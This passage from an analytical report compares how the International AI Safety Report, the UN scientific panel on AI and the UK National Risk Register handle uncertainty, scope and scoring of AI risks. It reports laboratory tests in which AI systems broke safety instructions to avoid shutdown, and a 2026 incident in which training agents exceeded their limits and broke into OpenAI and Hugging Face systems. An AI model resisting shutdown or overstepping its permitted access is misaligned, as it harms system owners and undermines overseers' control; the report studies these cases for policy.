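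Companies also hold much of the evidence. Anyone can study the main temperature records, but AI companies decide what to disclose about their models, and they cite commercial and safety reasons for withholding information. Bengio kept company representatives out of the process for the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies have reviewed drafts since then, and the 2026 edition puts an asterisk beside every source that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The asterisk is a good idea because assessors need company tests and readers should know who ran them, but it doesn't show what the companies left out.

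AI researchers have no shared physical model like those climate researchers use to estimate temperature from emissions and then crop losses from temperature. Their nearest equivalent is a set of scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's performance improves as developers use more computing power to train it. Bengio and colleagues report that this relationship has held while models grew about a millionfold in size, but they describe it as an observed pattern that could break down. It also predicts scores on technical measures rather than harm, and researchers have no agreed way to estimate the number of frauds or the chance of a pandemic from those scores.

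Finally, there is no record of past AI catastrophes, whereas climate scientists can study ancient warm periods, as DeConto and Pollard did. This objection applies only to tail risks, and it would apply to any AI assessment, not just one that copied the IPCC. Speed and secrecy make an "IPCC for AI" harder to run, but the lack of a model and of past cases would limit what its experts could conclude even with unlimited time and full access to company data.

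### From thirteen risks to eight

The 2024 and 2025 editions each covered 13 risks. The 2026 edition covers eight.

| Type of risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | The same four, with fake content under "criminal activity" |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
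| Effects on society | Jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, after extensive consultation. Their two main reasons are that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, which makes careful assessment most useful there, and that they want to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, including the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They also cite the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park, which singled out safety risks at the frontier but also recognised concerns about fairness and privacy.

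The first reason is less convincing because the new scope isn't limited to poorly understood risks. It still includes sexual deepfakes, which are among the best-documented AI harms. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the tools for making them are free or cheap and need no technical skill, so the danger hardly depends on the most advanced models. The new scope also excludes bias, even though the 2025 edition had listed biased outputs with scams and deepfakes as an established harm. "Emerging" therefore doesn't separate tail risks from present harms, and it is hard to see a rule that would keep deepfakes and exclude bias.

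Dividing the work with other bodies is a better reason for dropping topics, but it works only if someone else covers what the team dropped, with comparable methods and on a similar schedule. An official who wanted to know whether the evidence on bias had grown since January 2025 could not find out from the next edition.

The report did not become mainly about catastrophe when its scope narrowed. The section on loss of control shrank from ten pages to eight, while the section on fake content and crime stayed at five. Because the chapter is now shorter, both sections take up a larger share of it.

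### How the editions word uncertainty

The introductions explain which kinds of evidence the authors considered, but they don't define words such as "likely". The 2026 glossary has entries for terms from "adoption" to "zero-day vulnerability", but none for likelihood or confidence. The authors describe each risk in ordinary language, and their descriptions have changed:

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
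| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake content and crime | "Relatively well-documented" | Many incident reports, but no reliable statistics on frequency | "Well-documented", but systematic data still limited |
| Biological weapons | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | Systems show "some ability" to give instructions and solve problems | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that models would help novices |
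| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how plausible it is | "Implausible", "likely" or "modest-likelihood", depending on the expert | "Uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" |

The International AI Safety Report states clearly that criminal use of AI causes harm, but that the amount of harm is uncertain. This wording has hardly changed in two years because nobody has produced statistics on the amount. Most of the new numbers in 2026 measure what the technology can do. In one study, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%. An official could use these figures to judge whether labels work, but not to estimate how much money people lose.

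The 2026 edition also shows how a caveat can disappear when a report has no standard label for the strength of evidence. In the section on crime, Bengio and colleagues write that "one study estimated" that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. In the box of key points at the start of the section, they write "studies show" instead. Many busy readers will see only the box. Under the IPCC's rules, the authors would have had to rate the evidence behind the figure, and leaving out that rating would have been harder than changing the wording.

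On biological weapons, the International AI Safety Report moved from "no strong evidence" that AI helps to saying that developers could not rule it out. Both statements can describe the same inconclusive study, although they sound like opposite findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that access to a chatbot raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by 8 percentage points, with a 95% range from −4 to +20. One assessor could correctly report no strong evidence of an effect, and another that a large effect is possible. The second wording shifts the burden of proof from people who say the model is dangerous to people who say it is safe.

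The evidence also changed, because the 2026 edition could draw on the newer uplift study, which found that AI helped substantially. The report marks that study with its asterisk for industry sources. But the phrase about excluding the possibility comes from companies' explanations of their decisions. OpenAI, for example, switched on extra safeguards for two products as a precaution, while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. A reader who compares the 2024 and 2026 editions can't tell how much of the change comes from new results and how much from the companies' greater caution. A confidence level in each edition would have helped readers separate the two.

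On loss of control, the 2025 edition came closest to describing a distribution of opinion. Bengio wrote that some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The edition did not indicate how many experts held each view. The 2026 edition still describes disagreement but doesn't specify a time period, which makes the two editions hard to compare. Without a time period, an expert who thinks loss of control is very unlikely by 2030 but likely by 2100 could be described as finding it either implausible or likely.

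The 2026 report does more to explain the disagreement, by treating capabilities, harmful tendencies and deployment separately. On capabilities, it says that current systems fall short, based on evidence published before December 2025. The two earlier editions had reported a "broad consensus" on this. The 2026 sentence doesn't mention a consensus, and readers can't tell whether the consensus had weakened or the wording was just shortened.

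Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors with limited evidence and low agreement give no probability and instead explain what governs the outcome. Bengio and colleagues do roughly that for loss of control, so omitting a probability is defensible. But the report lacks a common label for strength of evidence, which would let readers see at a glance that the evidence is much weaker for loss of control than for deepfakes.

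When the report does use likelihood words, it doesn't define them. A table in the section on cyberattacks describes AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to online influence operations. An official used to the IPCC's definitions would read "very likely" as a different range from an official used to those of US intelligence. The table also quotes an outside source's prediction that influence operations will "almost certainly" become more sophisticated, so it combines terms from at least two sources without defining either set.

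A confidence scale would be easy to add, but it would not be enough. After the interim report, Bengio wanted the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were. Judging studies this way is harder than adding a scale, and more useful. The IPCC's experience suggests that a scale would not make authors do it, because under its 2000 guidance most authors used the table of terms and neglected the other steps. The later editions became somewhat more explicit, and in 2026 each section on a risk lists the main gaps in the evidence. Those lists are often more informative than a confidence level would be, though readers cannot compare them quickly across eight risks.

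### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

For the 2026 edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, supplied four scenarios for AI in 2030. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but don't assign them probabilities.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
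| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants but cannot reliably learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | The steady growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work but mostly lag at physical tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

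These scenarios resemble the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which also come without probabilities. Climate researchers then use each emissions scenario to estimate warming and damage. Bengio and colleagues, however, don't describe in their sections on crime, biological weapons and loss of control how the risk would differ if progress stalled or accelerated, although that is probably what a government would most want from the exercise.

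The edition also cites forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose surveys the previous section describes. The experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, and they expected self-driving vehicles to remain in limited use. In a separate pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would make six years of progress in two within the next few years, compared with 8% among superforecasters. These forecasts concern technology and its use, while the sections on biological weapons and loss of control contain no probability of harm.

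One forecast already looks much too low. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best systems scored under 2% when the test came out in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. By June 2026, about four months after the 2026 edition appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the first three of the test's four tiers and 88% on the hardest one, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

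The comparison is not quite fair to the forecasters, because the test changed. Digital Applied (2026) reports that a second version corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, after which all scores rose. The old version had probably marked some correct answers wrong, which would have lowered the scores the experts were trying to predict. "Undergraduate-level" also may not match the first three tiers exactly, but this matters less because Fable 5 did about as well on the hardest problems as on the rest.

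A single miss doesn't show that the forecasters were poor, since events should exceed a median forecast half the time. But experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so an assessor who relies on such forecasts should probably allow for faster progress than the median suggests. The miss is also a reason to link risks to scenarios. If the 2026 edition had described biological risk under "progress accelerates", officials who saw the new scores could have turned to that entry without waiting for the next report.

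### Too speculative or too cautious

In the interim report, panel members could record disagreements that the chair had not resolved, and Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, did so. He found the report's general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever people did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission and wanted more on how AI affects education, public information and democracy. Neither later edition has a section for such dissents.

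Seoighe's complaint about tone is hard to defend for the catastrophic risks, because in 2024 Bengio stressed that current AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control and that there was no strong evidence of biological danger. His request for broader coverage has held up better. The 2026 edition added a section on human autonomy, but it dropped bias and privacy, moving away from much of what he had asked for.

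The report has also arguably been too cautious in its claims. Stephen Casper, who helped write all three editions, is among the critics who think a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect new dangers. The treatment of hacking illustrates the problem. In May 2024 the interim report found no substantial evidence yet that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points.

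The 2024 statement may well have been accurate when the team wrote it, but an official deciding how much to spend on cyber defence could easily have taken it as reassurance. It would have justified waiting only if researchers had tested AI thoroughly and found it incapable, and it could also have meant that hardly anyone had run the tests.

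## The UN scientific panel on AI and the dispute over attention

Bengio's team left subjects such as bias and privacy out of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly because a new United Nations panel was about to cover AI more broadly. That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first assessment five months later. Its *Preliminary Report* covers child abuse imagery, deaths linked to chatbots, effects on jobs, inequality between countries and catastrophic outcomes in one document. Critics soon complained that the report gave catastrophe too much attention. People had made the same complaint about AI research and policy for years, and two political scientists have tested part of it.

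### Forty experts and a short deadline

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. An open call had drawn more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to TradeArabia. The members come from 37 countries and include computer scientists, economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

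The panel's members assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They publish a report every year and short "thematic briefs" in between, but don't recommend policies. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, so they leave out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological threats. Governments discuss the findings at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

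Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the panel's reports do not need government approval. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Bengio mentioned the political wrangling over those summaries and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Governments still choose the members, and the Dialogue sets the deadline. The panel first met in March, and Ressa told reporters that it wrote the report in about a month and a half. Wider consultation with outside experts is to follow.

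### Counted harms beside possible catastrophes

The panel reports each subject in its own way. These are some of its findings, with the words it uses for how certain or serious they are:

| Subject | Evidence the panel gives | The panel's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated child abuse imagery | A charity assessed more than 8,000 images and videos in 2025 | "Has proliferated rapidly" |
| Chatbots and mental health | Harmful responses in 9% of interactions; several deaths | "Linked to" deaths |
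| Jobs | A relative fall of about 15% for young US workers in exposed occupations; almost no effect in Denmark | No "clear conclusion" |
| Engineered pandemics | Studies in which AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs | Extent "poorly understood" |
| Loss of control | Laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown | Risk "grows significantly" |
| Catastrophe in general | Capabilities improve faster than methods of managing risk | "May lead to catastrophic outcomes" |

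Even harms that have been counted are hard to compare. The panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. That is 150 times the number of files the charity's analysts assessed, but the estimate is of victims rather than files, and neither figure is a worldwide total.

In the executive summary, the panel links flattering chatbots to "documented deaths", but in the chapter on individual wellbeing, it says that court cases "allege" that chatbots' failures led to deaths. Both can be accurate, since nobody disputes that these people died, and the courts have to decide what part the chatbots played. However, an official who reads only the summary could easily think the cause is settled too.

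One sentence in the summary also mixes present harms with catastrophic risks. Right after warning of catastrophic outcomes, the panel lists things novices might do with AI, from fraud to biotechnology. Fraud is already common, but it would take an extraordinary amount of it to cause a catastrophe, and the panel doesn't explain how that could happen.

### Consensus, gaps and "may"

The panel doesn't use a scale of likelihood or confidence in its report. It says that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings some members doubted.

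Ressa explained at the launch that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". Oppenheimer and colleagues had similarly criticised the IPCC in 2007 because the need for consensus tends to make authors set aside the more extreme possibilities. The panel's agreed sentence could be the same whether two or twenty of its 40 members thought a severe loss of control was likely within ten years, although a government would probably want to know which.

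The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and the panel does this best in its section on the economy. It sets out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages. It also gives a median from the Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey and notes that most of the disagreement in that survey was about what happens at a given level of AI progress. Bengio, however, told reporters that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of how AI will develop.

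The panel wrote no comparable passage on catastrophe. It had good reason not to rely on a median from the surveys of AI researchers, since those figures change so much with the wording of the questions. But it could have described the spread of opinion and the reasons for it without endorsing a number.

Near the end, the panel lists seven examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include productivity, jobs, engineered pandemics, the environment and the effectiveness of AI rules. Such a list helps readers see where the evidence is weak, but this one omits loss of control. Anyone who relied on the list would think the panel was surer about loss of control than about jobs, for which it has employment data from two countries. Elsewhere the panel says that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, but this describes an unsolved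 engineering problem rather than how well anyone understands the risk.

Otherwise, readers have to rely on words such as "may" and "might". The executive summary uses "may" both to estimate something that has already happened and to warn of something that never has. It says that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for some researchers who screen scientific papers, and that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to reserve "possible" for important developments whose likelihood they couldn't estimate. An AI assessment could use "may" in the same way, but only if it stopped using the word for everything else.

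Some of the most uncertain claims have no such word. The panel writes that AI is advancing "towards orchestrated agentic networks and, ultimately, self-improving systems". At the launch, Bengio called rapid self-improvement "just one plausible scenario" and said that progress could also stall. He added that governments need decisions that hold up in any of these scenarios. That is sensible advice, but the report outlines a short-term, a medium-term and a long-term stage, and includes no scenario in which progress stops.

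### Complaints about the July report

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked the panel to adopt calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty, publish its methods, show minority positions and define how much agreement counts as consensus. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

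They also objected that the panel warns about companies testing their own AI models but relies heavily on evidence from companies and groups close to them. Bengio's other report marks such sources with an asterisk, but the panel doesn't. An asterisk would be easy to add and would at least let readers see how much of the evidence came from companies.

Tucker and colleagues thought the report foregrounded catastrophic risk and treated widespread present harms much more thinly. Their complaint is only partly convincing. The full report has roughly ten pages on human rights, misinformation, children, language and mental health, and a few paragraphs on loss of control spread over several sections. But in the executive summary, the paragraph on catastrophic outcomes is slightly longer than the one on harms that are already happening. Most busy officials will read only the summary, so the complaint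 is fair about the part that matters most to them.

News coverage shifted the balance further. Le Poidevin's Reuters report on the day of publication began with the warning that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The closest statement in the executive summary is the narrower one that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will follow instructions, which they can fail to do without causing a catastrophe.

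Salvaggio (2026) made a different objection in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who build them. He thinks this undermines one of the report's better findings, that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. A definition alone probably won't decide who pays for damage, but other official bodies may copy this one. The question of responsibility came up again in September, after an incident.

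### A brief about one incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the limits set for them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The UN's page for the brief calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to loss of control. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the research group METR, and other studies. It defines loss of control in almost the same way as this report.

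The brief handles uncertainty better than the July report. The panel separates what the incident showed from what could happen with more capable systems, and it doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It says some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others consider them highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood is available. This is close to the IPCC's 2010 guidance for cases where evidence is limited and agreement is low.

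In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present "in a real system, not a laboratory". This makes the incident stronger evidence than the earlier experiments, in which researchers had set up conditions that encouraged models to misbehave. Still, it happened during training and tests of hacking ability, where OpenAI gave the agents difficult security problems.

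The incident shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often. To estimate a rate, the panel would need to know how many similar agents ran without causing trouble, and for how long, and companies hold most of that information. According to the UN's page, no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A shared database would improve the count of small failures, but it could not show what share of them would lead to a severe one, because no severe one has happened.

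OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the activity, but the panel warns that their success doesn't show people will keep control of more capable agents. It also doesn't treat its own uncertainty as evidence of safety. A similar warning would have been useful beside the 2024 interim report's finding on automated hacking.

The press release is less careful than the brief is in drawing its main distinction. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a broad conclusion based largely on one incident, and gives no level of confidence. It also offers a more ordinary explanation, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel calls this the default interpretation, and its critics think it should have gone no further than that explanation.

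### Misaligned agents or a careless company

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel's brief lets a disputed story about catastrophe draw attention away from a company's responsibility. They object to the panel's choice of incident, its description of that incident, the remedies it discusses and how little it reveals about how it works.

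The critics think the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. The critics object to phrases that treat the agents as the culprits, such as the claim that they "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward. The panel does explain that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from corporate choices, but the critics think it does not follow this caution afterwards.

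Their main conclusion is that liability for corporate misbehaviour "already suffices as grounds for action". A government doesn't have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to hold a company liable for breaking into someone else's computers. This is an advantage because a policy based on a disputed probability can lose its justification when the estimate changes.

The critics are right that the panel should not need a catastrophe to justify action, but their explanation is compatible with the panel's. When AI safety researchers call an agent misaligned, they often mean that its training rewarded something other than what its developers wanted. The critics describe much the same problem and add that the developers should have foreseen it. A company can be negligent in training a misaligned agent, just as a factory owner can be negligent in running a faulty boiler, but engineers would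 still need to find out why the boiler failed.

Liability suits the Hugging Face incident well because one company ran the agents, another suffered the damage, and both could estimate the loss. It works much less well for a catastrophe. At $2.2 million per death, the rate implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's AI dashboard, a billion deaths would come to $2,200 trillion, or nearly twenty years of the world's economic output. No company could pay that, and there might be no court left to order payment. A company that knows it can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

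The panel recognises this problem. In a passage the critics quote, it describes liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but notes difficulties with causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm. It also discusses insurance. The panel did consider liability, then, though the critics can reasonably think it gave the subject too little weight.

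They have a stronger case on the choice of topic. In July the panel listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and how well AI rules work. Ressa said at the launch that the members had had a big discussion about a brief on children. The first brief was about loss of control, which was not among the listed subjects. The panel had reserved the right to respond to pressing issues as they arose, and this incident was one. But its 40 members have other jobs and can write only a limited number of briefs, and the panel has not published its rule for choosing topics.

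### The distraction argument and a test of it

The dispute became prominent in 2023. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether humanity risked losing control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

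People who make this argument often worry that the public may become less concerned about present harms and that officials may spend their limited time and money on unlikely events. They also worry that companies may benefit, because warnings about godlike machines make their products sound powerful and draw attention away from what the companies are doing now.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the first of these effects in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The participants then said how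 much different AI risks concerned them.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they read. The sample is large enough that a big effect would probably have been detected, and the finding is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

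The experiments are less informative about governments. Someone filling in a survey can express concern about every risk, but a parliament only has time for a limited number of bills. The participants also read just a few headlines on one occasion, and years of coverage might affect people differently, especially if journalists gradually stop reporting on ordinary harms. A survey of the public also can't show whether companies use talk of extinction to avoid regulation.

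Researchers could test the claim about officials more directly by counting the hearings, staff and money that governments devote to each kind of AI risk. They could then check whether spending on present harms falls when spending on catastrophic risks rises. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a new incident or a change of government could affect both kinds of spending. On current evidence, talk of catastrophe probably doesn't make the public care less about deepfakes, but it could still take up pages and working time in an assessment, as the panel's first choice of brief suggests.

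### When present harms add up

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and catastrophes are separate risks competing for attention, as both sides of the distraction dispute usually assume. The usual account describes a "decisive" risk, in which a very capable AI system causes an abrupt disaster, for example by escaping human control. Kasirzadeh describes a second, "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken societies until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

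Each harm on this path can look manageable when assessed alone. Manipulation and deepfakes make people less willing to believe public warnings. Cyberattacks leave power grids and hospitals less reliable. Surveillance and lost jobs weaken trust in governments and their ability to respond. Then a major attack or economic crisis occurs, and institutions that would have coped twenty years earlier fail together. This account doesn't require any AI system to become smarter than people or pursue its own goals.

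A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose a severe shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a healthy society fails to absorb one shock in a hundred. The yearly chance of collapse is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If accumulated harms mean that society fails to absorb one shock in ten, the yearly chance rises to one in 1,000. If a collapse would kill a billion people, the expected toll rises from 100,000 deaths a year to a million. An assessor who recorded only the direct damage from deepfakes and hacking would miss the additional 900,000 expected deaths a year.

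Nobody knows how to measure the share of shocks that a society would fail to absorb, so the calculation illustrates the argument but does not support it. Societies also adapt by patching software, passing laws and learning to distrust suspicious videos, so some harms may fade faster than new ones build up. Kasirzadeh shows that accumulation is a coherent possibility, but not that it is under way.

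Campaigners could also use this argument to describe almost any harm as a step towards extinction, because nearly all of them do weaken society slightly. To be useful in an assessment, such a claim would need specific causal links that evidence could contradict. For example, assessors could ask whether people in places with many deepfakes have become less likely to follow official advice during a flood.

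The panel lists this problem among its evidence gaps. It says that the route from individual interactions with AI to effects on whole societies "remains poorly understood", and that existing studies capture snapshots but "not the cumulative trajectory". It also says that AI is gradually eroding the shared reality that democracies depend on. These passages contain much of what an entry on accumulative risk would need, but the panel doesn't connect them to its warning about catastrophic outcomes.

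If Kasirzadeh is right, sorting harms into present and catastrophic would be misleading, but assessors could still sort claims about harms by their evidence. A count of deepfake victims measures a present harm, and assessors can improve it with better surveys. The claim that deepfakes will help bring down a government in a future crisis is a storyline, even though the deepfakes already exist. Deepfakes would then need two entries, with a reference from one to the other.

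### What the panel has announced for 2027

The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. On its page for the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises more consultation, work with other scientists and further thematic briefs. The page includes no announcement about a scale for likelihood or confidence, a rule for choosing topics or a way to record dissent.

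Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a working group on capabilities and risks, which could agree on a definition of risk and possible thresholds for evaluating it. It recommended that the definition cover malfunctions, malicious use and loss of control. The July report covers all three but doesn't define risk. It criticises AI companies for setting their own risk thresholds without standard tests or outside checks.

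The panel could improve its work by May, without new research, if each member privately rated the evidence for the main findings before the group discussed them, as the IPCC's guidance suggests for its authors. The panel could then publish how the ratings divided. With 30 findings and two minutes for each, this would take each member about an hour. Members would need to be able to abstain, since a specialist in African languages may have no basis for rating the evidence on engineered pandemics. On some subjects, only a handful of the 40 members might answer.

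## Risk matrices and probability models for AI

The British government rates national emergencies on a numerical scale, and plots floods, power cuts, terrorist attacks and pandemics on a single chart. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel's first assessment puts its risks on such a scale. Researchers have begun to build probability models for AI, using methods from nuclear power and computer security.

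### The UK National Risk Register

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The newest edition, published in July 2026, covers 95 risks. Officials score each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and, separately, for impact, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Likelihood is the chance that the event happens at least once within a set period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. For deliberate attacks the period is two years, because such threats change faster. Impact covers harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. The thresholds for deaths and cost in this table come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025):

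| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The thresholds imply a monetary value of a life that varies by level. At the bottom of level 2, nine deaths count the same as £10 million, or about £1 million each. At the bottom of level 5, 1,001 deaths count the same as £10 billion, or about £10 million each.

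The two time periods also make the likelihood scores harder to compare than they look. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years gets a score of 3. A flood with the same constant yearly chance would have a 9.7% chance over five years, so it would get a 4.

Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, and they rate the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact as catastrophic. This is a sensible basis for deciding how many hospital beds to plan for. But a tail risk may be one of the excluded extremes and so never be scored, much as the IPCC left fast ice loss out of its 2007 range.

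The scores can also change abruptly. A failure of the water supply had the lowest impact score in the 2025 edition and the highest in 2026, after further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services. If a score can change this much for water systems, which engineers have run for well over a century, a first score for an AI catastrophe would probably be at least as unstable.

### Where AI appears

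In the 2026 guide, the government treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. It says, for example, that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. The guide's new entries include attacks on data infrastructure and a large digital outage modelled on the global IT failure of July 2024.

Jarvis (2026) was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss of control. His ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, made no commitment but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

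Government plans are changing faster than the register. In October, Narayan (2026) told parliament in the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were developing a response for cases where AI agents cause serious harm, and that the government was considering how to have near misses identified and reported. Records of near misses would give future scorers some data, though they would not show how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

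### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The British government also classes AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does its damage gradually. It last included chronic risks in the National Risk Register in 2020. In July 2025 it published them separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, from climate change to skills shortages. The 2026 guide keeps chronic risks separate and still refers readers to the 2025 analysis.

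The government's reason is that probabilistic assessment works less well for lasting, systemic problems. The register scores how likely an event is to happen at least once in a given period. AI-enabled fraud, for example, is certain to happen, so it would get the top likelihood score every year, whether losses doubled or halved.

For each chronic risk, officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped its connections with other risks. They didn't score likelihood or impact. The four-page chapter on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, child abuse material and job losses, and notes that frontier AI might be used to design bioweapons, but it doesn't mention loss of control.

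Officials divided the risks by how fast they develop, but AI fits this division badly because biased hiring software causes harm slowly, whereas an AI-assisted biological attack would be sudden. The analysis therefore links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which the register scores as three separate risks according to their scale. Officials responsible for each register entry must now show how chronic risks affect it. Readers can follow the link, but the likelihood scores don't show how much of the danger comes from AI.

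Assessments of chronic risks also go out of date. The Government Office for Science, which helped design the chronic-risk method, replaced AI scenarios it had developed only in 2023 with *AI Scenarios 2030*, because AI capabilities, investment and use had changed so much.

### How a matrix can rank two risks wrongly

The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised charts like the register's in his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He measured risk as probability multiplied by harm, and proved that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, about fuel leaks scored under a US military safety standard.

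The same thing can happen with the British scales. All the figures in this table are invented, and the deaths are deaths in Britain:

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12.6 |
| Chemical leak | 4% | 900 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| New disease | 10% | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
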